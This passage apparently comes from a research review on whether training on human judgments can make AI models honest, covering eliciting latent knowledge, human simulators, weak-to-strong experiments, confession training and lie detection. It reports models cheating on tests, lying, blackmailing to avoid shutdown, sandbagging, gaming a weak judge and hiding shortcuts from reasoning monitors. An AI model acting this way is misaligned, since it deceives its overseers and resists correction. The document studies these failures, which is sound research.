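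Some of an AI's beliefs can't be inferred from its behavior, even in the familiar environment. Bellot and colleagues call an AI's decision about a person fair, according to the AI's beliefs, if the AI expects the result would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. They prove that any record of behavior is compatible both with the AI expecting no difference and with it expecting a large one.

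In the medical example, the observer knows the AI's goal but not its model of the world, whereas in the theorems about the evaluator, the agent's model can be accurate and its goal is uncertain. Watching the agent in more environments is also less useful for honesty. Testing it on more snippets that the engineer can judge would catch many bad agents, but an evaluation simulator would pass every test.

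*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a similar result about testing a finished model. If a model can detect signs that it is being tested, a finite set of behavioral tests can only narrow its underlying aims to a class of possible aims that would all produce the same results. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to comply perfectly when the prompt made the test explicit and to behave differently when the signs were subtler. Behavioral tests are still useful for finding failures, but passing them shows only how the model behaves under the test conditions.

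### What the theorems leave open

Friedl and colleagues write in their abstract that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behavior is certain to produce an honest agent. Theorem 5.2 is narrower because it applies only to strategies that are indifferent between robustly capable agents. Here, a strategy is indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it may produce either.

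This condition already contains much of the conclusion, because developers who cannot rule out the simulator cannot be certain of honesty. The proof also shows that perfect labels do not help them rule it out. Prosaic researchers can still deny that real training is equally likely to produce an honest model or a simulator.

The theorem also doesn't estimate how often the simulator would appear. It holds whether half of all training runs produce one or only one in a billion does. So of the three claims behind the word "wasted", it establishes only that behavioral methods offer no guarantee, and only for strategies that meet its conditions. Theorem 5.1 comes closer to predicting failure because real evaluators do make learnable mistakes, but it also assumes an agent that gets the best possible score on everything, which real agents do not.

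Inductive bias could make one agent much more likely than the other. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes a common explanation for why neural networks do well on new data, that training favors simpler solutions. This explanation assumes that simpler solutions are better. For honesty, translating the agent's beliefs would have to be simpler than simulating the evaluator, and the theorems don't establish whether it is.

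Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that developers could not safely rely on a favorable bias anyway. They imagine an AI that negotiates a deal by email and must not disclose private messages. One policy never discloses them, and another discloses them only when nobody would notice. Both policies comply and earn the same reward when the developers would notice a disclosure. But the second policy may earn more when they wouldn't, because disclosing a message may close the deal, much as the evaluation simulator earns more when labels are predictably wrong.

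Baum and colleagues accept that inductive bias may favor one policy, and they do not predict which one a given training run will produce. They object that developers cannot check the result in the cases that matter, where violations go unnoticed. This objection seems too strong for the code example, because the developers could plant a subtle fault without telling the engineer and see whether the agent reports it. Reporting it would be some evidence of honesty. But the agent might recognize a planted fault as a test, and the developers cannot plant faults that nobody understands.

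Feedback based on a model's internals could break the tie. Friedl and colleagues assume that developers cannot directly observe an agent's beliefs. If developers could, they could reward answers that match those beliefs, and an honest agent would outscore a simulator wherever the two disagreed. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as a direction for research. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a related method for reducing hallucinations (false statements that a language model makes up). It trains a copy of a model using rewards based on probes that read the original model's activations, not the copy's.

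However, a probe can also be reliable in training but fail on harder questions. An agent can then learn to give whatever answer passes the probe, and the proof of Theorem 5.2 still works with the probe in place of the engineer. Reading internals therefore avoids the theorem's conclusion only if the probe stays accurate where human judgment fails.

Developers could also stop using an evaluator's approval as the objective. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a model to estimate how probable statements are, given a fixed set of data. The data would mark most text as someone's claim, so the model could treat "the bridge is safe" and "an engineer wrote that the bridge is safe" as different statements. Users would ask about statements of the first kind. This training has no evaluator whose approval the model could learn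 to predict, so Theorem 5.2 does not directly apply.

The ambiguity could still return if the model came to treat "the bridge is safe" as meaning that people would call it safe. Bengio and colleagues expect the model to interpret such statements as facts about the world instead, because one fact can explain many people's claims, but they say this assumption needs testing. They also acknowledge that their design only partly solves ELK, since a model might have knowledge it cannot put into statements.

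Friedl and colleagues set this last difficulty aside by assuming that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. In the code example, both have the variable "this snippet is correct", and the only doubt is whether the agent will report its value. With an ontology mismatch, the agent's model might lack this variable, and then the formula for honesty would not define an honest answer. The assumption makes the developers' task easier, yet they still get no guarantee. But because of it, we cannot learn from the theorems how much harder a mismatch would make honest training.

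## The case for methods that work in practice

Friedl and colleagues' theorem does not establish how often training on people's judgments will produce a human simulator, so a prosaic researcher can still expect it to usually produce honest models. Christiano and colleagues describe optimists about alignment as holding one of two beliefs, usually without stating it.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting a model to report what it knows, may turn out to be easy in practice, even for arbitrarily intelligent systems. If training a model on questions people can answer isn't enough, researchers may find another method that works, perhaps by reading the model's internals. Differences between the model's concepts and ours would then never cause trouble in a real system.

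The other is that ELK will be a problem only for superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at almost everything, and that weaker systems can help solve it first. Developers would train those systems with methods that break a hard task into pieces people can judge. In debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.

Christiano and colleagues had not met anyone who thought ELK would be a real problem that people could live with forever. Living with it would mean letting AIs build a factory in Tanzania without being able to find out whether it made drones designed to kill everyone. So both camps eventually want honest answers from very capable AI, but they disagree about what it takes to get them. If ELK is easy, a behavioral method could be a permanent solution. If weaker systems are going to solve ELK, a behavioral method only has to work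 until they do, but developers would also have to hold off building superintelligence until then.

### Why truth might be easy to find

In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Collin Burns (2022) argues in detail for something like the first belief. He takes what he calls a "non-worst-case" view of ARC's problem and wants to use structure that real networks turn out to have.

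Burns proposes searching a model's activations for truth without any human labels, and does not defend behavioral methods. He thinks training on human feedback will stop working once models make claims that nobody can assess. He also avoids using a model's answers, because they are mostly predictions of what a person would say. The search treats questions people can answer and questions they can't in the same way, so success on the answerable ones is some evidence about the rest. Success with human labels is weaker evidence, because people can't reliably label the questions they can't judge.

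Networks learn to represent whatever helps with their task. Image models learn to detect edges, and language models learn to track whether a passage's tone is positive or negative. Burns expects truth to be useful to language models too. A passage that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate, so a model that tracks accuracy can better predict what comes next.

Useful features also tend to have a simple form. A feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so a weighted sum of the activations shows how strongly the feature is present. In the best-known example, from networks that represent words as lists of numbers, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen". If truth is also a direction, a simple probe can detect it.

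Truth has logical properties that Burns expects very few other features to have. For example, if a statement is true, its negation is false. Suppose a candidate feature gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.1 to "Paris is not in France". The two values add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A feature that responds to geography might give 0.9 to both sentences, and the search would discard it without anyone having to label either sentence as true or false.

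The feature for what a human would say passes this test too, since people who think Paris is in France also deny that it isn't. But Burns expects a model to represent only a few such truth-like features. Representing what is true and what people think is true may often be useful to a model, but representing what Bill Gates in particular would think seldom is. He guesses that the search would leave one to three bits of uncertainty, or two to eight candidates. He thinks even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

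Researchers could find the model's own belief among them by using questions so hard that no person knows the answer. The feature for human opinion should stay near 50% on these, while the model's belief should be close to 0% or 100%. Once the researchers knew which feature was which, they could use the model's belief on all questions. They would need to start with the hard ones because people fooled by a photograph over the SmartVault's lens are confident, so both features would be close to 0% or 100% in that case.

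A model might also represent what a misaligned AI would say, and that feature would be confident on the hard questions too. Burns tentatively suggests that an AI that lies on purpose has to keep track of when it is lying. The honest and misaligned speakers disagree exactly where the misaligned one lies. Researchers could therefore have the model simulate both speakers, and the one whose activations better predict the disagreements would be the liar.

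The consistency rule seems to be the weakest part of this. A feature that registers only whether a sentence contains "not" gives 0 to the first sentence about Paris and 1 to the second, which also add up to 1. Burns's method includes a step meant to remove this signal. According to a later review posted under Burns's article, the step does not always work, and other researchers have offered proofs that arbitrary features can satisfy the rule. There could then be far more than eight candidates, most of them unrelated to truth.

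Burns was careful about what he and his collaborators had established. Their first version of the method could often sort statements into true and false without labels. He wrote that this did not show that:

- future models will represent truth in a simple way when people don't know the answer
- existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense
- researchers can tell what a model believes from what a human would say
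- the method can recover superhuman knowledge
- the method can detect lies by a model that is actively deceiving people

He did not think the method was ready for real applications either.

ARC's problem is to distinguish what a model believes from what humans think, and the models of 2022 may have been too weak to test whether a method can do this. Burns guessed that they represented only something like what a human would say is true. If so, they had no separate belief for the method to find, and experiments on them could not show whether it would find a stronger model's own beliefs or that model's representation of human opinion.

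A stronger model might also know things without connecting them to language, as the game-playing program MuZero does. Burns would try a prompt suggesting that the text could come from a truthful superhuman writer, to encourage the model to work out what is true. He assumed throughout that the model was not trying to hide what it knew.

His argument also bears on behavioral methods, but its implications for them are unclear. If a model represents truth as a direction, a reporter that reads it off is very simple, so training that favors simple solutions might well produce a direct translator. But if the model also represents human opinion as a direction, the human simulator is just as simple, and favoring simplicity doesn't help select the direct translator over it.

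### What five bad models in a hundred would mean

Burns relies on how networks usually turn out, which is sensible only if nothing is looking for the exceptions. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris distinguished a hostile AI, which looks for gaps in its oversight, from gradient descent, which doesn't.

Suppose training could end in any of 100 models, all equally likely, and 5 of them are human simulators. A developer who trains one model has a 5% chance of getting a simulator. An adversary who could choose among the 100 would pick a simulator every time. If researchers then find a change to the training that rules out four of the five simulators, the developer's chance falls to 1 in 96, or about 1%, but the adversary can still pick the one that remains.

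In ARC's game, these researchers have made no progress, because the breaker can point to the one remaining simulator. But they have removed about four fifths of the developer's risk, which is a good reason to work on methods with known counterexamples, provided that bad outcomes really are rare.

Shlegeris says that when people disagree about a process that isn't working against them, they should argue about the actual distribution of outcomes. Experiments can help with that, but the results may not be reassuring. He cites an argument by Evan Hubinger and others that more paths lead to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training for the sake of some other goal, than to robust alignment. They assume only that most of the models training could find are bad, not that training is aimed at finding a bad one. If 95 of the 100 models were simulators, the developer would have a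 95% chance of getting one.

The original 5% also assumes that training has no preference among the models, but predictable mistakes in human labels give it one, as they did in the SmartVault. Suppose such mistakes make each of the 5 simulators k times as likely as each of the 95 honest models. The chance of getting a simulator is then

5k / (5k + 95)

| How much likelier the labels make each simulator (k) | Chance of getting a simulator |
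|---|---|
| 1 (no preference) | 5% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 19 | 50% |
| 100 | 84% |

A training process that always found the highest-scoring model would produce a simulator every time, just as the adversary did. Real training is less thorough, so k depends on how many predictable mistakes the labels contain and how strongly training optimizes for the last few points of the score. Better labels lower k. Developers can also leave out questions whose labels they distrust, which makes the two reporters tie again and, in this example, restores the 5%.

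Counting a method's failures is no longer enough once a misaligned model exists, because the model can look for gaps in the method. Shlegeris imagines ten smart people checking an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden dangers, and expects the AI to come up with one they miss. A test meant to catch a hostile model should therefore have almost no gaps. But a method that makes bad models rarer is useful even if it has gaps, because a model that training never produces can't look for them.

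Researchers use behavioral methods both to train models and to test them, and this argument supports the first use much better than the second. In practice the two are hard to separate. A model that became misaligned partway through training could behave well just to get through the rest of it.

Unlikely failures can also add up. Shlegeris mentions the possibility that a terrorist joins the people labeling the data. He thinks this isn't very likely, but that there are probably 100 dangers about as plausible. If each had an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 63%. He thinks it's worth some people's time to eliminate such dangers one by one, which is closer to what prosaic researchers do than to the search for one method that always works.

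### What practitioners expected in 2025 and 2026

There is fairly good evidence that training can make real models behave better. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, describes some of it in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models from early 2025 would blackmail people to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic then made training data aimed at misbehavior like the blackmail. Starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the rate of such misbehavior fell to essentially zero.

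Anthropic also uses a broader measure, in which one AI tries to get the model to misbehave and another judges the result. Claude Opus 4.5 did better still on this measure that November. Leike calls it very imperfect but the best available. One worry is that models behave well because they recognize a test. Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, and the final model was less aware of them and less misaligned. Leike therefore thinks test awareness explains only a small part of the progress.

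These results make it hard to argue that behavioral methods achieve nothing, but Leike does not claim they will keep working. He says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, he expects many current approaches to stop working in the same way. He compares alignment under those conditions to improving a score on a test that the researchers can't look at and don't fully trust.

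In 2025 Leike's team spent a good part of its effort on hard tasks with no clear way to check the answer, and made little progress. Leike doesn't know why, though he suspects that reasoning did not help with the tasks the team had labels for. Tasks with no clear way to check the answer are closer to ARC's problem than blackmail is, since anyone who reads the transcript can recognize blackmail.

Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, had expressed the same satisfaction and worry two months earlier in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thought most current language models were pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what an average person would want, he would probably choose Claude. But he remained very worried about later models.

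Boaz Barak (March 2026), one of the researchers behind OpenAI's work on confessions, made the bolder claim in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that AI had arguably passed the level at which reliable human supervision could keep it safe, and that alignment was still improving. He connected this to the absence of very significant scheming or collusion among models, which lets developers use one model to monitor another. If he is right, prosaic methods already work somewhat beyond the point where humans can reliably judge what models do.

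How strongly improvements in measured alignment support this case depends on what the measurements can detect. Developers can train away only the misbehavior that they or their monitors notice, so measured alignment would improve even if unnoticed misbehavior did not decline. A monitor that learned from human judgments may share people's blind spots. If it knows more than people do, developers still need it to report what it knows, which is the same problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Barak himself warns that if models began to scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard. He also lists dishonesty among the problems that researchers have not fully solved, and says that alignment is not improving fast enough to match the rising stakes.

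Leike and Barak also disagree about whether AI can finish solving alignment. Leike thinks people do not have to align superintelligence themselves and only need a model they can trust that is as good as they are at alignment research. He expects them to be able to check its work because it is in their own field. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that AI agents have already found better ways to reduce failures such as deception than experienced researchers proposed. A commenter on Leike's post objected that closely related models would make the same subtle mistakes, with no independent group to catch them. Barak expects alignment to need many more rounds of experiments, with AI as an assistant. He does not think developers can wait for AI to solve the problem, because they keep deploying it in higher-stakes settings.

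Neel Nanda (2025), who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is more pessimistic about superintelligence but still defends imperfect methods. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, he argues that without a breakthrough, neither behavioral methods nor interpretability will provide highly reliable safeguards against it, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He used to think interpretability was the only realistic way to reach that reliability, but now thinks this argument holds behavioral methods to a standard that interpretability can't meet either.

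Nanda suggests strengthening behavioral methods by training a model to be more forthcoming, tempting it into revealing its intentions, or putting the same question to many copies that can't coordinate and looking for inconsistencies. The last method might expose a liar who has to invent a story, but not a human simulator, because every copy would predict the same human. A commenter warned more generally that a method that gets the truth out of an experimental model may do worse on a product, because companies work much harder than researchers to make their models sound friendly.

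Nanda would combine as many imperfect checks as possible. Two checks that each miss 10% of deceptive models together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but the second check adds nothing if both miss the same models. Checks that depend on the same human judgments tend to miss the same models, and Nanda values interpretability partly because its errors may be different.

Much of his case concerns AI that is powerful enough to be dangerous but not yet superintelligent, which he expects to be far easier to evaluate than superintelligent AI. By December 2025 his team had stopped trying to understand models completely and turned to work it could test on current ones, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He told 80,000 Hours that if people get the early stages right, they can be pretty confident that a system isn't sabotaging them.

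Opinions about superintelligence itself still differed widely in late 2026. In a debate that August (gustaf 2026, *Transcript*), Yudkowsky said he expected aligning it to be beyond current human institutions. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new organization, Resolution, signaled strong disagreement.

Christiano's view in November 2026 was closer to the practitioners' than his demand for a worst-case solution might suggest. According to the summary that Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published with the interview *Paul Christiano*, he thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking (models exploiting flaws in their scoring) will help for the next few generations of models. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will find the solution themselves as they rapidly improve. He and his colleagues had attributed a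 similar belief to optimists in 2021. But he also told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. In that case, the few generations for which better graders help could pass very quickly.

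## Whether honesty carries over to questions people cannot check

Prosaic alignment researchers expect a model that learns to be honest on questions people can check to stay honest on questions they can't. Researchers can't test this directly, because they can't mark the model's answers to questions nobody can check.

Researchers can still imitate questions that people cannot check. Sometimes they train a model on easy questions, test it on hard ones, and grade its answers with a key they kept out of the training. Sometimes they use a weak model in place of the human judge. The weak model labels the training data, making some mistakes, and the researchers check whether a stronger model trained on those labels copies the mistakes.

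Neither arrangement automatically tests ARC's counterexample. An honest model and one that satisfies its judge give different answers only if the judge is wrong, the model knows the right answer, and the model can predict the judge's mistake. If the model can't predict the mistake, its own best answer may also be its best guess at what the judge will say. A good result could therefore mean either that honesty carried over or that the model couldn't predict the judge's mistakes.

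### A weak model as the judge

A team at OpenAI that included Collin Burns and Jan Leike ran the best-known experiment of this kind. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used language models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had taken about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. For each task, the team did the following:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, meaning that they gave an already trained model some further training on the task. This model was the teacher, and it labeled a new set of questions.
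2. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score was the ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model could do if it used everything it knew.

Their measure is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student recovers:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75 of the gap. A student that did no better than its teacher would get 0, and one that learned as much from the weak labels as from correct ones would get 1.

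Students nearly always beat their teachers, but by how much depended on the task:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, and often more than 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the smallest teachers, but sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
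| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Predicting people's preferences is the task that matters most for alignment, because developers use models that do this to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers improved it.

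They also tried some improvements, though no method worked on every task. The most successful was an extra term in the training objective that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. On the language questions, this raised the median share recovered by the largest student with the smallest teacher from about 25% to nearly 80%. Going up in small steps, with each model labeling data for a slightly larger one, helped with chess, but only a little on the language questions and not at all with preferences.

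### Which mistakes the students copied

A student that recovers 75% of the gap may still be copying its teacher. Suppose the teacher scores 60 and the student 75 on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the student misses 2 of the 60 that the teacher got right. The student's other 23 mistakes are then on questions the teacher also got wrong, and because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, both gave the same answer. The student therefore agrees with the teacher on 58 + 23 = 81 questions, more than the 60 the teacher got right.

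Burns and colleagues found this pattern on all their tasks. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which they took as a sign that students were copying some of the mistakes. By itself this is weak evidence, since some questions may be hard for every model. In the example, the ceiling model misses 20 of them too.

The way accuracy changed during training is better evidence. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. The student seems to have learned the task first and the teacher's mistakes afterwards. Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language questions and about 5 more on preferences. But the researchers could only find that moment by looking at the correct answers, which nobody will have for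 a superhuman model.

This is roughly what ARC would expect. Burns and colleagues mention the human simulator by name, and note that with unlimited data, plain training on the teacher's labels should produce a perfect imitation of the teacher. Friedl and colleagues' theorem on learnable mistakes gives the same result for an agent that gets the best possible score.

But larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. A few students trained with the extra confidence term matched the truth better than they matched the labels they had trained on. This should not have happened if stronger models always tended to simulate their judges.

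The experiment partly separates an honest model from one that satisfies its judge, because the two would answer differently wherever the teacher was wrong. Real students fell somewhere in between. It is much less clear whether the students could have predicted the teacher's mistakes. A large language model has read a great deal of human writing and probably has a detailed idea of what people believe, but it has had little reason to learn how a small model goes wrong. Burns and colleagues warn that models may avoid imitating the judge more easily in their experiment than they will with people. In their tests with artificial teachers, students learned less of the truth when the teacher's errors were easy to imitate. The encouraging effect of size could disappear, or reverse, if larger models are also better at predicting people.

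They are also cautious because the large models had already read plenty of text by people who could do these tasks, which may have made it artificially easy to get the right answers out of them. For the largest models, putting five worked examples in the prompt often worked about as well as fine-tuning. A superhuman model's knowledge of how a SmartVault plan defeats the camera would be different, because no person would have written it down.

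Later theory suggests how far the encouraging part can go. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors and traces them mainly to the teacher's quality and the training objective. This implies using a good teacher and not training for too long. Under certain assumptions, the student improves on the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, since a student could also disagree with its teacher by being wrong in new ways, and they are hard to check when nobody knows the right answers.

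In 2023, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, produced a test that looks more like the SmartVault. It concerns measurement tampering, in which an AI makes every measurement of success look good without succeeding, as it would by taping a photograph over the vault's camera. Fabien Roger and colleagues made four sets of text examples, each with several measurements of whether some outcome had occurred. The task was to tell, when all the measurements looked good, whether the outcome was real or something had interfered with the measurements. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most of the sets but were far from perfect.

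The models in this benchmark could predict the measurements accurately, including the misleading ones, so a model that just repeated what the measurements showed was a real possibility. That possibility may have been missing from the weak-to-strong experiment. However, people designed the tampering and could recognize it, so a method that passes might still miss a kind of tampering that no person had thought of.

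### Paying a model to confess

Since then, developers have also tried rewarding honesty directly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes confessions that list every instruction the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything the model was unsure about. Admitting to cheating never lowers the reward for the answer, so the model can keep the reward it got by cheating and get more for admitting it.

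OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The share of misbehavior that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half the cases, and about 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

The training mostly made vague confessions more definite. In a later comparison, Barak and colleagues found that before training, the model often said it was unsure whether it had misbehaved, and that afterwards it was much more likely to say it had and that this broke an instruction. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test of sandbagging, which is when a model does badly on purpose. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not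 say it was trying to stay under a score that would prevent its release. An overseer would most want to know the motive in such a case, so this omission seems more serious than "borderline" suggests.

OpenAI's researchers looked for deliberate omissions among the failed confessions and found none, before or after confession training. The failures came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. That is good news about GPT-5 Thinking, but it leaves open whether the training can make a dishonest model honest, because this model may just have learned to be more thorough.

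An experiment with a weak judge comes closer to ARC's problem. OpenAI asked a model to write texts whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and used a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and the judge increasingly accepted it. The same judge scored the confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

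Barak and colleagues explain this by the difference between finding a fault and checking one. The judge often missed a wrong word count by itself, but could easily confirm it once the model pointed it out. They make the argument precise: even if a false denial fools the judge half the time, honesty pays as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. In general, confessing earns more when

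chance that the judge accepts an honest confession > chance that the judge accepts a false denial

In ARC's case, the inequality can point the other way. The percentages here are invented:

| | Judge accepts an honest confession | Judge accepts a false denial | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence has the wrong number of words | 98% | 50% | Confessing |
| A plan tampers with the vault's camera in a way no person would notice | 90% | 99% | Denying |

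The honest confession does worse in the bottom row because the judge may not understand or believe the explanation. A false denial nearly always succeeds because the judge sees nothing wrong. The model could also confess to something small, such as a badly worded sentence, and look thorough.

The word-count experiment therefore can't distinguish an honest model from one that satisfies its judge, because confessing earned the most reward and both would confess. It does show that developers can sometimes get even a flawed judge to reward the truth, which is very useful wherever faults are easy to confirm. But ARC's counterexample depends on a fault that the judge can't find even by looking for it.

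Developers can push the inequality back toward honesty. They could give the judge more time and computing power than the model, or add a large bonus for confessing to something serious. They could also plant opportunities to cheat and reward the model for reporting ones the judge would have missed. They would hope that the model then also reports cheating when nobody planted the opportunity. Whether it does is still the question this training was supposed to answer, but the developers would at least have rewarded honest reports in cases the judge would have missed. However, the model might learn to recognize the planted opportunities, as it might with planted faults in code.

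A model might also confess honestly to what people ask about but not mention what they never thought to ask, as Barak and colleagues point out. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept and did not train at large scale, so it is too early to say how the method behaves when a model has had much more training to satisfy the confession judge.

### Models trained to lie

Researchers who want to know whether training can remove dishonesty need a dishonest model, and the easiest way to get one is to make it. Anthropic did this in November 2025 and tested a range of techniques in five settings where models said things they believed to be false. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* summarizes the results. General honesty fine-tuning, on examples of honest answers, was among the best techniques and raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%.

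A gain of 38 points is large for such a simple method, and it suggests that a model can learn honesty in one setting and use it in another. But 35% of the answers still weren't honest. The researchers also knew the truth in all five settings, as would any competent judge. A human simulator that learned to give the answer a well-informed person would accept could show the same improvement.

Anthropic also asked the models, separately, whether what they had said was true. As lie detectors for their own statements, they had AUROC scores between 0.82 and 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest statement. Asking would therefore often expose lies, even from models trained to lie. The summary concludes that consistent strategic deception doesn't arise easily. This is reassuring about models that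 lie, but a human simulator could still affirm an answer that people believed, as it could on the MASK benchmark of Ren and colleagues.

How much these results mean depends on whether the models were lying at all. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, argue that many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes both good and bad results on them hard to interpret. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green might still believe it is blue, might have come to believe it is green, or might say "green" by reflex, with no belief involved. *Did you lie?* surveyed seven families of such models and found only limited evidence in most of them that the models held the hidden beliefs. Their makers had usually checked that the models said false things, but not what the models believed.

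This affects honesty training as well as lie detection. If a model says "green" by reflex, training it to say "blue" corrects a habit, and we learn nothing about lying from it. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models that reason in writing before they answer, and used that reasoning to confirm what each model believed. This is a clear improvement, but it works only while a model's written reasoning shows its beliefs.

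In a separate 2026 study, Anthropic fine-tuned models to say whether they had lied and tested how well this skill carried over to new kinds of lies. The models reached an AUROC of 0.95 on kinds of lies that had appeared in training, but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. That was barely better than models that were only instructed to make the same judgment, and larger models given only the instruction often outperformed the fine-tuned ones.

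The method works much less well than the 0.95 alone would lead one to expect. People could still identify the new lies, so the step from familiar to unfamiliar lies was probably smaller than the step from questions people can check to questions they can't. These results make it hard to assume that a model which learns to be honest about one thing will be honest about everything. They don't refute the prosaic position, though, since larger models generally did better even without special training.

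### Describing the judge to the model

Another approach, Evaluation-Conditioned Training, is to accept that the judge is flawed and tell the model so. Harris and colleagues do this by labeling the training examples with descriptions of the judges.

They tested this by giving a small language model an addition problem with one-digit numbers and a user's proposed answer, then asking it whether the user was right. Half the proposed answers were wrong. Each judge had a level of suggestibility, s, between 0.5 and 1.5. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing. If the user was right, it earned at least 1 point for agreeing and nothing for objecting.

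Because s averaged 1, a model that could not see it would earn as much by agreeing with every wrong answer as by correcting every one. This is another tie of the kind that worried ARC. A model that could see s would do best to correct users when s was below 1 and agree with them when it was above 1. After training, Harris and colleagues set the label to zero, a judge who could not be flattered at all, and counted how often the model agreed with a wrong answer:

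| | Wrongful agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with labels in random order | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The top row adds up to 100%, which suggests that the untrained model agreed with nearly everything. Random labels had no effect, so the improvement depended on the labels being correct. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs with very different outcomes. In six runs the model learned to use the labels, and in the other three it stayed sycophantic. If those three stayed near 48%, the other six averaged about 8%. The runs differed only in their random starting point, so a developer who trained one model would have had about a one in three chance of getting a sycophantic one.

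This experiment can distinguish an honest model from one that satisfies the judges it trained with. A model that learned to please the average judge would have kept agreeing with wrong answers, as the models without labels did. But the honest model had to generalize less than it might seem, because correcting the user already earned more reward from half of the training judges, those with s below 1. The model only had to continue a pattern in which less suggestible judges favored more corrections. The program that assigned the rewards also had the correct answer to every sum. The test would be more like ELK if even the least suggestible judge in training made mistakes that the model could see and the judge could not.

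Harris and colleagues tried something like that with political writing. They trained a model on slanted texts, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, each labeled with its slant. When they then asked for an unbiased text, the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, against 49.8% for a model trained without labels. None of the training texts showed it what "unbiased" looked like, so it must have used what it already knew. But the original model, before any slanted training, was even-handed 82.0% of the time. The labels restored part of what that training had removed, and did not get the model to do anything it couldn't do before. The graders were also language models, closely related to the one that wrote the training texts, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as evidence only of the effect's direction.

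Harris and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that developers may describe their judges inaccurately, and the model will then learn from the inaccuracies. They reply that it's easier to describe how one gives feedback than to give perfect feedback, which seems right for known biases but helps less with mistakes that developers don't know they are making. The second is that the model may disregard a description of a judge who could not exist. If asked for the answer that an all-seeing judge would approve, it might report what it knows, or it might give the answer that people imagine such a judge approving. We can't tell which from the sums, because for sums the two answers are the same. Harris and colleagues don't claim to have solved this, but they think the method could still be useful for aligning early AI systems that help find better methods.

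### What happens when honesty costs points

In the experiments so far, an honest answer usually earned at least as much reward as a dishonest one. By contrast, Google accidentally created an incentive to conceal in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Modern models often reason in writing before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs of shortcuts, or reward hacking. In this run, Google let the penalty for shortcuts depend on the model's reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them.

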